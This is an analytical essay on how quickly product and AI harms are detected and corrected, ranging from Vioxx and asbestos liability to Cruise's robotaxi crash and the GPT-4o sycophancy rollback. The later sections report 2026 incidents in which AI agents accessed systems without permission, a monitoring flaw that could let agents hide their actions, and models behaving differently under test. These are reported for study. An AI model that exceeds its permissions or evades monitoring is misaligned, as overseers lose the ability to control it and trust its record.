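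Buyers can punish a firm much faster when a substitute is on the same shelf. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that the painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak killed one person and made 60 ill. Buyers can also punish a firm that may have done nothing wrong. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, though a US government study later attributed the acceleration to drivers.

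In each of these examples, people could connect a sudden event with a brand. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that buyers react less, or perhaps not at all, when a harm is small, rare, concealed, hard to trace or many years away.

### Suing over an old harm

A court can act after buyers and investors have missed a harm, but the plaintiff has to show both that the product can cause her illness and that it did so in her case. Average risks may not be enough to prove the second point. The relative risk of 1.92 in the APPROVe trial means that Vioxx accounted for about 48% of the heart attacks, strokes and similar events among its users. On that evidence alone, each patient's heart attack was slightly more likely to have had another cause. Merck could have caused tens of thousands of heart attacks and still had a reasonable defence against each patient who sued, unless the patient had more specific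 evidence.

After a long delay, a plaintiff may not know which company to sue. Many firms made DES, and women whose mothers had taken it decades earlier often could not find out which one had made the pills. In 1980, the California Supreme Court allowed these women to claim damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Most other state courts have refused to apply this rule to products such as asbestos, lead paint and tobacco, and some have rejected it even for DES, according to *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010).

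Plaintiffs must also sue within a limitation period, often a few years. If the period starts when they use the product, it may end before they fall ill. Many American courts therefore apply a discovery rule, which starts the period when plaintiffs know, or should know, that they have been harmed and what probably caused it. IndustryWeek's *Liabilities Now and Long Ago* (2004) reports injury law specialist Mark Rahdert's view that courts were becoming more willing to hear cases many years after the alleged wrong. Companies could even be liable for their predecessors' actions.

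The discovery rule leads to arguments about when a victim should have known. Shareholders sued Merck in November 2003, and the law gave them two years from when they discovered the alleged fraud. Merck argued that the public debate about VIGOR had given them enough warning by November 2001. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 2010, because evidence that Merck's naproxen explanation might be wrong did not show that Merck disbelieved it. A company can thus call the evidence inconclusive while it is selling a product, then argue that victims sued too late because they should have understood that evidence sooner.

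Some laws also set a final deadline for suing, counted from the sale, whatever the victim knew. In the European Union it has been ten years. For most of the DES daughters who developed cancer, a ten-year limit would have expired before they had any reason to sue. New EU rules extend the limit to 25 years for injuries that appear slowly, but only for products that go on sale after early December 2026.

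### When the firm cannot pay

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the company has. Asbestos can cause disease decades after people inhale it, and the American manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the resulting claims. Hiller, who studied the litigation, argues that powerful companies can postpone, and sometimes escape, liability for such diseases. But a large company is also more likely to have the money to compensate victims, and Hiller does not consider Johns-Manville's bankruptcy reorganisation a travesty of justice.

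Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that the long wait between exposure and disease gives companies time to arrange their affairs so that victims can collect little. A manufacturer can move the dangerous part of its production into a small separate company. If workers fall ill 20 years later, the small company may have closed, and even if it survives, it cannot pay more than it owns. In the payoff model, this caps L, so raising the legal penalty above the cap adds no deterrence.

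Ringleb and Wiggins found that the rate at which small corporations entered hazardous industries changed substantially after American liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They suggest that companies may often have been shedding dangerous work to protect their assets. Small firms could have entered for other reasons, but the finding is a reason to worry that stricter liability can move a hazard to firms with fewer assets to lose.

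Later research gives only partial support to this argument. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that strict liability laws in US states, which hold polluters liable even if they were not careless, reduced the frequency and severity of accidental toxic releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their numbers had not necessarily grown. Both studies can be right, because people usually notice a spill much sooner than a disease that takes decades to develop.

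Other companies respond to a distant liability by getting bigger. *Growing Out of Trouble?* found that when scientists identified a new carcinogen that a company's workers had been exposed to, the company tended to buy large businesses in unrelated industries, especially if its finances were weak. These purchases may protect managers' jobs, but they could also leave more money for people who fall ill if the new businesses are profitable.

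### Are lawsuits necessary?

Polinsky and Shavell think that for many widely sold products, lawsuits over injuries to customers cost more than they are worth, partly because they add little to the safety that buyers and regulators already achieve. Journalists and regulators have strong reasons to look for dangers in a popular car or drug, so buyers should hear about many of them without a lawsuit. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft grew about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, but researchers found no fall in the fatal accident rate that they could link to this increase. The two sides in a lawsuit also spend, together, more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

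The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* raises the concern that courts may be harsher on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones. If so, the threat of lawsuits could discourage companies from introducing products that would be safer overall.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that buyers take time to learn about a danger, and the product keeps hurting people in the meantime. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Journalists and regulators can also first learn about a danger from lawsuits. If courts stopped hearing these cases, buyers and regulators would learn less about dangerous products and do less about them.

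They also consider aircraft a poor test of the effect of lawsuits, because manufacturers have to build planes that stay in the air whether or not anybody can sue. John Graham's study of car safety, which both sides cite, found that liability was usually one of several reasons for safety improvements and sometimes seemed to speed them up. The benefit of that is modest if a defect would otherwise have come to light within months, but could be large if it would have stayed hidden for ten years.

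Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that they do not want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They doubt that lawsuits reveal much about such products, since problems with them are likely to come out anyway. They also suggest that the government could inform buyers better, at modest expense, by publishing up-to-date records of product problems online.

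Vioxx and the Chevrolet Cobalt are evidence against them on this point. Both were widely sold and closely regulated, yet only lawsuits brought out Merck's unpublished trial data and GM's change to the ignition switch. A public complaint list would probably not have revealed either danger, since neither product had drawn an unusual number of complaints. But two notorious failures cannot show how often lawsuits are needed.

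Polinsky and Shavell argue that if buyers and regulators overlooked a safety measure because they lacked information about it, a court may overlook it for the same reason. But courts can order a company to hand over its documents, which worked against Merck because it had run the trials and kept the results. If a company has never tested for a harm, its files may contain little that a plaintiff can use, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason not to run the test.

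## Which AI failures show quickly, and were they corrected quickly?

A company that has never tested for a harm may have no incriminating files, but a self-driving car's cameras record its crashes. Companies that run AI systems on their own computers can also log what those systems do and change them without recalling a product. If easily traced harms are corrected quickly anywhere, they should be in these cases.

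### Uber's crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

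The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona's lax oversight. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Uber's sale of its self-driving unit as a sign that companies with lax safety lose their place in the market. Uber sold the unit in December 2020, nearly three years after the crash that killed Herzberg. The sale valued it at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). But the $7.25 billion valuation also came after the crash, so investors who knew about Herzberg's death still thought the unit was worth billions.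 Uber was trying to become profitable by the time of the sale and might have sold an expensive research project anyway.

### Cruise and the race with Waymo

Cruise is a better test, because there is more evidence of what its staff were thinking. General Motors owned about 80% of the company, whose main rival was Waymo. In 2022, Cruise launched a paid robotaxi service in San Francisco before Waymo did, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was publicly proud of being first. Fortune (2023) reported that GM wanted $1 billion in revenue from the business by 2025. Cruise's internal target was to operate in ten cities by the end of 2023, according to ABC7 News' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*.

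Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024) quotes one who said they were not, "and we would say as much", and another who thought Cruise had launched a little too early. A third said the company had tested the cars thoroughly and that in 2022 even small problems could lead it to stop the whole fleet. Several said the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, became preoccupied with expansion in 2023. One said Vogt was deciding where to send cars "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment.

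This is good evidence that Cruise was in a hurry, but weaker evidence that hurrying caused the accident that followed. One employee's complaint comes close to showing that it did. Staff joked that a car might run over the mayor's cat, because the cars could not see objects near the ground.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph and seriously injuring her.

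Vogt and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify taking the fleet off the road. The accident count alone supported them, since Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was more concerned with how the accident had happened, because a car that drives off with somebody underneath it might do so again. The California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the accident, only two months after another state agency had authorised driverless services in the city, according to KQED. Cruise then halted its cars across the country, and in November it recalled them to update the software.

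The legal standard made it easier to suspend Cruise quickly. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the agency can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. It did not have to show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The DMV suspended Cruise both because of the accident and because Cruise had not mentioned the dragging when they met on 3 October. By that morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, including some who briefed the regulators. Cruise's leaders later acknowledged that they had not described it in the first meetings. They had planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and answer any questions.

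The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise's staff say they played or tried to play the full video, though a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Cruise claimed to have given regulators the entire video immediately, but the DMV says it had to ask for a copy and got it ten days after the meeting.

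Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. The firm could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, though GM was one of the firm's clients.

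Cruise later admitted to more than Quinn Emanuel had found. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility in November 2024 for giving the car-safety regulator NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. Cruise had left the dragging out of its written account of the accident and did not add it in a second report ten days later.

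But Cruise had also sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide the dragging. More likely, its staff were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the accident. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi alone, and one executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege". The company never corrected its public statement after learning about the dragging, and its head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

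The car had recorded nearly everything, and Cruise had the complete footage within hours, but the DMV learned the most important fact from someone else. Good evidence speeds up a regulator's response only after the regulator receives it.

### What the accident cost Cruise

Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine in the federal case and offered another state regulator $112,500, tiny sums for a business that cost GM $1.3 billion in 2024. It also settled with the injured woman for $8 million to $12 million. The suspension did far more damage, much as the grounding cost Boeing more than its fine did.

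GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024. Barra cited the time and expense of expanding it, along with growing competition (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). She did not cite the accident, but it probably contributed to the decision, because it had kept Cruise's service off the road for more than a year while Waymo expanded into new cities. High costs might have led GM to the same decision later even without the accident.

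Other car crashes involving AI have not brought such a quick response. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA says that Joshua Brown's death in 2016, when his Tesla crashed on Autopilot, did not prompt the US government to regulate. The adviser links at least 25 confirmed deaths since then to AI in American cars.

Tesla says that a driver must supervise Autopilot, so after a crash there is always a person to blame, whereas the Cruise robotaxi had nobody in the driver's seat. Drivers can also be blamed for less serious failures. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no apparent reason. Cars with this kind of fault often get hit from behind, and experts at first blamed the human drivers following them. As with the GM ignition switch, people were slower to suspect the product because they already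 had a familiar explanation.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. By Sunday, the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

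The whole episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

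OpenAI's testing missed the problem partly because none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally had good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

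The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. It was also too small to reveal a rare harm. If the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 50,000 people would probably include no such case, while ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would include about 5,000.

OpenAI's two accounts mention no rival, so this is poor evidence about racing. But the company had a commercial reason to trust the trial's result, since a chatbot that people like is good for business. The testers who disagreed had only an impression to support their view, and the numbers were favourable. OpenAI has since promised to block a release because of such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

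OpenAI reversed the update after watching how people used the model over the weekend and reading their feedback. Nobody had yet shown that the update had made anyone ill or led anyone to do something dangerous. The company reacted to visible behaviour that might cause harm, which is much faster than waiting to count the people harmed. It also didn't need to know the cause, because it could restore the old version and investigate afterwards.

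Those conditions were unusually favourable for quick correction. The change was sudden, so users could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. The old version was still available, and OpenAI could easily restore it. If the model had become slightly more flattering every month for two years, no sudden change would have prompted complaints, and OpenAI would have had no obvious version to restore.

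### Incidents that went unnoticed

AI agents use software and websites to carry out tasks on their own. In 2026, several of them gained or tried to gain access to systems they had no permission to use. Each incident happened at a definite time, as a car crash does. The table shows when the developers and other people learned about each incident.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
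|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | By September | September |

The shortest delay was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which raised the alarm itself. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. The developer took about two months to discover the Medicare incident, and the Australian government heard about it only the following month. Anthropic disclosed its breaches more than three months after the first one, and Google's incident was confirmed about four months after it happened.

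These dates don't fit easily into a simple division between acute harms that people notice and diffuse harms that they miss. A car crash leaves an injured person, a damaged car and often a witness, but an agent that enters a computer system may leave only a few lines in a log that nobody reads without a reason.

A victim may notice an attack by an AI agent without realising that an AI was responsible. Human hackers attack large organisations all the time, so a security team that finds an intruder would suspect a person. These common attacks hide the agent's, just as ordinary heart attacks hid the ones caused by Vioxx.

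Developers have better evidence than outsiders. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need an agent's activity logs, details of the tools it used and information about how it was built. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this material because companies contribute voluntarily and some of it is sensitive. Mandatory reporting laws are only beginning to change this. Even the developer may struggle to find the cause of a failure. Ezell and colleagues note that it was not obvious to OpenAI why GPT-4o had become sycophantic.

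The known incidents are probably a small part of the total. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its models' past activity. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of that activity may have been harmless, but the organisations had to rely on OpenAI to check its records and tell them.

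### Did the pauses correct anything?

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

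In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These responses were quicker than those in the older cases. OpenAI acted within weeks of learning about the Hugging Face attack, much faster than the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. The pauses also count against the view that no company would ever give up time to its rivals. But a two-week pause may set a company back only slightly, and OpenAI had reason to fear that another attack would do more damage. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company gave up the revenue it would have earned.

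A pause, like a grounding, prevents harm only while it lasts, unless the company changes something before resuming. OpenAI says it tightened security, cut off internet access and had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed.

The September incident happened after the August pause, which suggests that the first set of changes was inadequate. The incidents discovered in August do not suggest this, because they happened before the pause. The Medicare incident, for example, happened in June, so its discovery in August is a sign of better detection.

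The number of known incidents can rise even as a system becomes safer. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents cause 50 incidents a month and its monitors catch 20% of them, so it detects ten. The company then halves the number of incidents to 25 and starts catching 80% of them, so it detects 20. The public sees the number of incidents double, although the actual number has halved.

To separate the two effects, investigators would have to date incidents by when they happened and run the new monitoring on the old records. They would also need to know how much work the agents did in each period, since a company that doubles its number of agents may well double its number of incidents. OpenAI's review of past activity is the right kind of exercise, but a list of affected organisations would not be enough to calculate a rate.

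The monitoring may also be unreliable. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. If agents had used it, the number of recorded incidents might have fallen while the danger grew. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

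OpenAI's tests also found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had repaired the underlying fault in February, before anybody realised it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. Organisations using the tool stayed exposed until the developers published an update, after OpenAI reported the flaw to them.

### Would a catastrophe come with a warning?

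In debates about AI risk, a warning shot is a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough for them to recover from. Some people expect dangerous abilities to develop gradually, so that weaker systems cause smaller accidents before stronger ones can cause a catastrophe. They expect developers and governments to see those accidents and correct the problem in time. The Cruise suspension and the pauses of 2026 are evidence for this view, since in each case people acted after a failure that killed nobody.

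The most serious objection is that some harm is irreversible. The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but regulators could still ground the aircraft afterwards. If an AI system caused human extinction, or took control in a way that people could not undo, nobody could correct the failure and there would be no response time to measure. Small accidents help only if many of them happen before the first large one, and nobody can be sure that they will.

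A simple model helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a certain kind of failure has a 5% chance of being catastrophic each time it happens. Otherwise it is a warning shot, and there is some probability q that people respond by removing the cause. The chance that a catastrophe comes before the correction is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95q)

If people respond to every warning, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, because the first failure might be the catastrophe. The chance rises to about 10% if they respond to half of the warnings, and to about 34% if they respond to only one in ten. Acting on warnings therefore greatly reduces the danger but cannot remove it. The history of other products is not very encouraging about how often people respond to warnings. For example, the near miss with the DC-10's cargo door did not prevent a later fatal crash.

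The model's assumption that the warnings and the catastrophe have the same cause also favors the optimists' case. If the causes differ, early failures may mislead people. An AI system that goes beyond its instructions because it misunderstands them needs a different remedy from one that does so deliberately and hides it. Developers who have solved the first problem could become overconfident about the second.

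Corrections also tend to remove the failures that people can see. OpenAI withdrew an update whose flattery became obvious within a weekend, but a subtler version might have passed the same tests and stayed in use. After many rounds of this, the remaining faults would mostly be hard to detect, so a long period without accidents might be less reassuring than it looks. Test results are similarly less informative when models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, because the tests can then miss faults.

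Most software faults have nothing to do with human extinction, so it would be a mistake to treat every embarrassing failure as a sign of catastrophe. If governments restricted AI after each one, they would lose useful products and people would take later warnings less seriously. Those who expect warning shots can also point to agents' unauthorised activity in 2026 as an early failure fairly close to what pessimists had worried about.

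The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a harm that has become difficult to prevent. The FAA faced a version of this dilemma after the first 737 MAX crash.

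How much evidence a government should demand depends on the consequences of being wrong. A company that pauses for 11 days over a false alarm loses 11 days. A permanent ban is much harder to reverse, so it would need a stronger case. Temporary restrictions are therefore easier to justify on weak evidence, especially where the harm could be irreversible, although a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals.

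## Which AI harms build up without a visible event?

Some of the harms people fear from AI would build up gradually, unlike a robotaxi crash or a break-in by an AI agent, which happens on a particular day even if nobody hears about it for months. A chatbot user might see a little less of her friends each month, or a doctor might slowly get worse at spotting tumours. To find out whether AI is responsible, researchers need a background rate, a comparison group and a way to rule out other causes. The table gives these for four possible harms.

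| Possible harm | Background rate | Comparison group | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | About a third of people in industrialised countries are lonely | People who use chatbots less or not at all | Lonely people seek out chatbots |
| Loss of skill | Skilled people make mistakes anyway, and some make more than others | The same people before they had AI | Different cases, heavier workloads |
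| Fewer jobs for young workers | Hiring rises and falls with the economy | Young people in jobs that AI affects less | Remote work, interest rates |
| Damage to shared information | Falsehood and distrust are much older than AI | Almost nobody, since AI affects what everyone reads | Politics, social media |

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In the best-known trial, from MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else,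 such as the holidays.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt at the start. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, and those having a bad month might have chosen to spend more. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

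In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. After three weeks, they found no significant overall difference between the groups in social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. These results are mildly reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. A simple comparison of two groups this size would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

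A chatbot's design can make people more attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging in manner from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of them every weekday for four weeks. Those with a warmer version felt six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. They also enjoyed the warmth less over time. Warmer versions were at first rated 11 points more engaging than colder ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only four points.

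Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health after four weeks, but this does not show harm. Any harm would affect many people, since a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

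The latest evidence comes from an experiment similar to those in which people gave up Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. If 200 people in 1,000 start above some threshold for loneliness, a shift of that size would leave about 173 above it. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

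Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result suggests that an AI can displace human contact without acting as a companion. The evidence is fairly weak. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 36, and participants knew how long they had given up AI for, so some may have felt better because they expected to. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or wider well-being. Giving up AI also didn't help heavy daily users more than light ones, as it should have if the harm came from time spent using it each day. It did help long-time users more than newer ones.

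Few studies last long enough to detect a harm that builds up. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who still used it intensively reported lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured app use, well-being and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to the app because they had lost touch with friends. The study also has no follow-up data on the other 743 users.

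*CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Warm chatbots probably make people more attached to them, and AI may slightly reduce people's contact with each other. The experiments have not shown that chatbots make most users unwell, though none lasted more than about a month or focused on children.

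### Loss of skill

People may get worse at a task when they are used to having help with it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied clinics in Poland that had started using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before.

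No doctor could have noticed such a decline in her own work. In an invented example, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds growths falls from 25% to 20%. She would need to compare about 1,250 colonoscopies before the change with as many after it to distinguish that fall from chance at z = 3. If she did 100 unassisted colonoscopies a year, the later set alone would take more than 12 years. A patient whose growth she missed might not fall ill for years either, and he would have no reason to blame the software because she had not used it in his colonoscopy.

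The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed. Once doctors had the AI, they may have used it for the patients they thought most likely to have growths, leaving lower-risk patients for the unassisted colonoscopies. The doctors may also have been busier. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and then have all the doctors work without it.

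Even if the decline is real, patients might be better off overall, because trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths with AI than without it. The loss of skill would then matter when the software failed or was unavailable, and in training new doctors who had never learned to work without it.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

A company can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anybody. An applicant who gets no reply cannot tell whether the company gave the work to an AI, hired somebody else or cancelled the vacancy. The effect of AI on graduate hiring can therefore appear only in statistics.

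*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records and reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Comparing people in different jobs over the same period removes the effect of a recession that hits everyone equally, but not of anything else that hit these jobs in particular. For example, rising interest rates may have hurt software companies more than hospitals.

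Remote work is a more specific rival explanation. Many jobs that AI can do, such as programming and customer service, can also be done from home. New employees learn a lot from sitting near experienced ones, so employers whose senior staff work from home may find beginners less productive and hire fewer of them. That could produce the same gap even if AI had no effect.

One test of the remote-work explanation is whether the pattern holds in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. The economists reported that it did in the first version of their study, released in 2025. The timing also fits AI somewhat better, because remote work spread in 2020 and the gap opened after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But employers may have taken a couple of years to notice that beginners were struggling at home, so the timing isn't conclusive. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but it would be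 rash to attribute all 19% to it.

A gap between two groups also does not measure how many jobs were lost. Some young people who would have become programmers may have found other work, and the paper's title indicates that displacement is not widespread. The harm would be greater if people who miss out on a first job never catch up, but nobody can measure that yet for this generation.

### Damage to shared information

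AI could make it harder for people to find out what is true by filling the internet with plausible falsehoods, drawing readers away from organisations that check facts, or giving people a reason to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Of the four possible harms, this one has the weakest evidence. Americans' trust in the news media had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, so a further fall would be weak evidence of harm from AI. There may also be no country where people don't encounter AI-generated material to use as a comparison.

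*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could see and date that loss in their own figures. Turkish readers may also have learned less about their government, but any such harm is much harder to detect because nobody can observe what they would otherwise have read.

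### Suicides linked to chatbots

Like a crash, a suicide is a distinct event, usually with a date and an official record. But it is hard to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, because people also die by suicide without ever using one, and those who do use one may already be in danger. Heart attacks in Vioxx patients were hard to attribute to the drug for similar reasons.

In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of the app's characters for months. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* to argue that testing a chatbot's replies one at a time can miss the danger, because a long relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a rule. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and similar lawsuits, so no jury decided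 whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts instead of getting him to seek help. OpenAI replied that he had had these thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can give good advice many times and still do serious harm in a few replies, and a boy already at risk could have been especially vulnerable to those replies.

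The companies changed their products without waiting for a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI also published test results suggesting that its newer models handled difficult conversations about suicide much better. These changes came far sooner than comparable changes in social media. An identifiable victim and a long written record of what the chatbot told him probably sped them up, even though the cause remained in dispute.

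National statistics are unlikely to resolve that dispute. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 243 million Americans used chatbots weekly by December 2025, though it may count people twice if they use two chatbots. At a round figure of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 24,000 deaths a year would be expected among that many people even if chatbots had no effect. If nothing else affected the suicide rate, chatbots would have to cause about 470 extra deaths a year to stand out at z = 3. In practice the rate rises and falls for many other reasons, so an even larger number could go unnoticed.

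The same figures mean that many people who die will have used a chatbot recently by coincidence. Lawsuits also reveal only the deaths that a chatbot might have caused. Nobody sues when a chatbot persuades someone to call a helpline and she survives, so the known cases cannot show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

Mengesha and colleagues try to measure something easier, how often chatbots respond badly. They estimate two quantities for the United States. Exposure is the number of conversations in which someone seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm is the number of those in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

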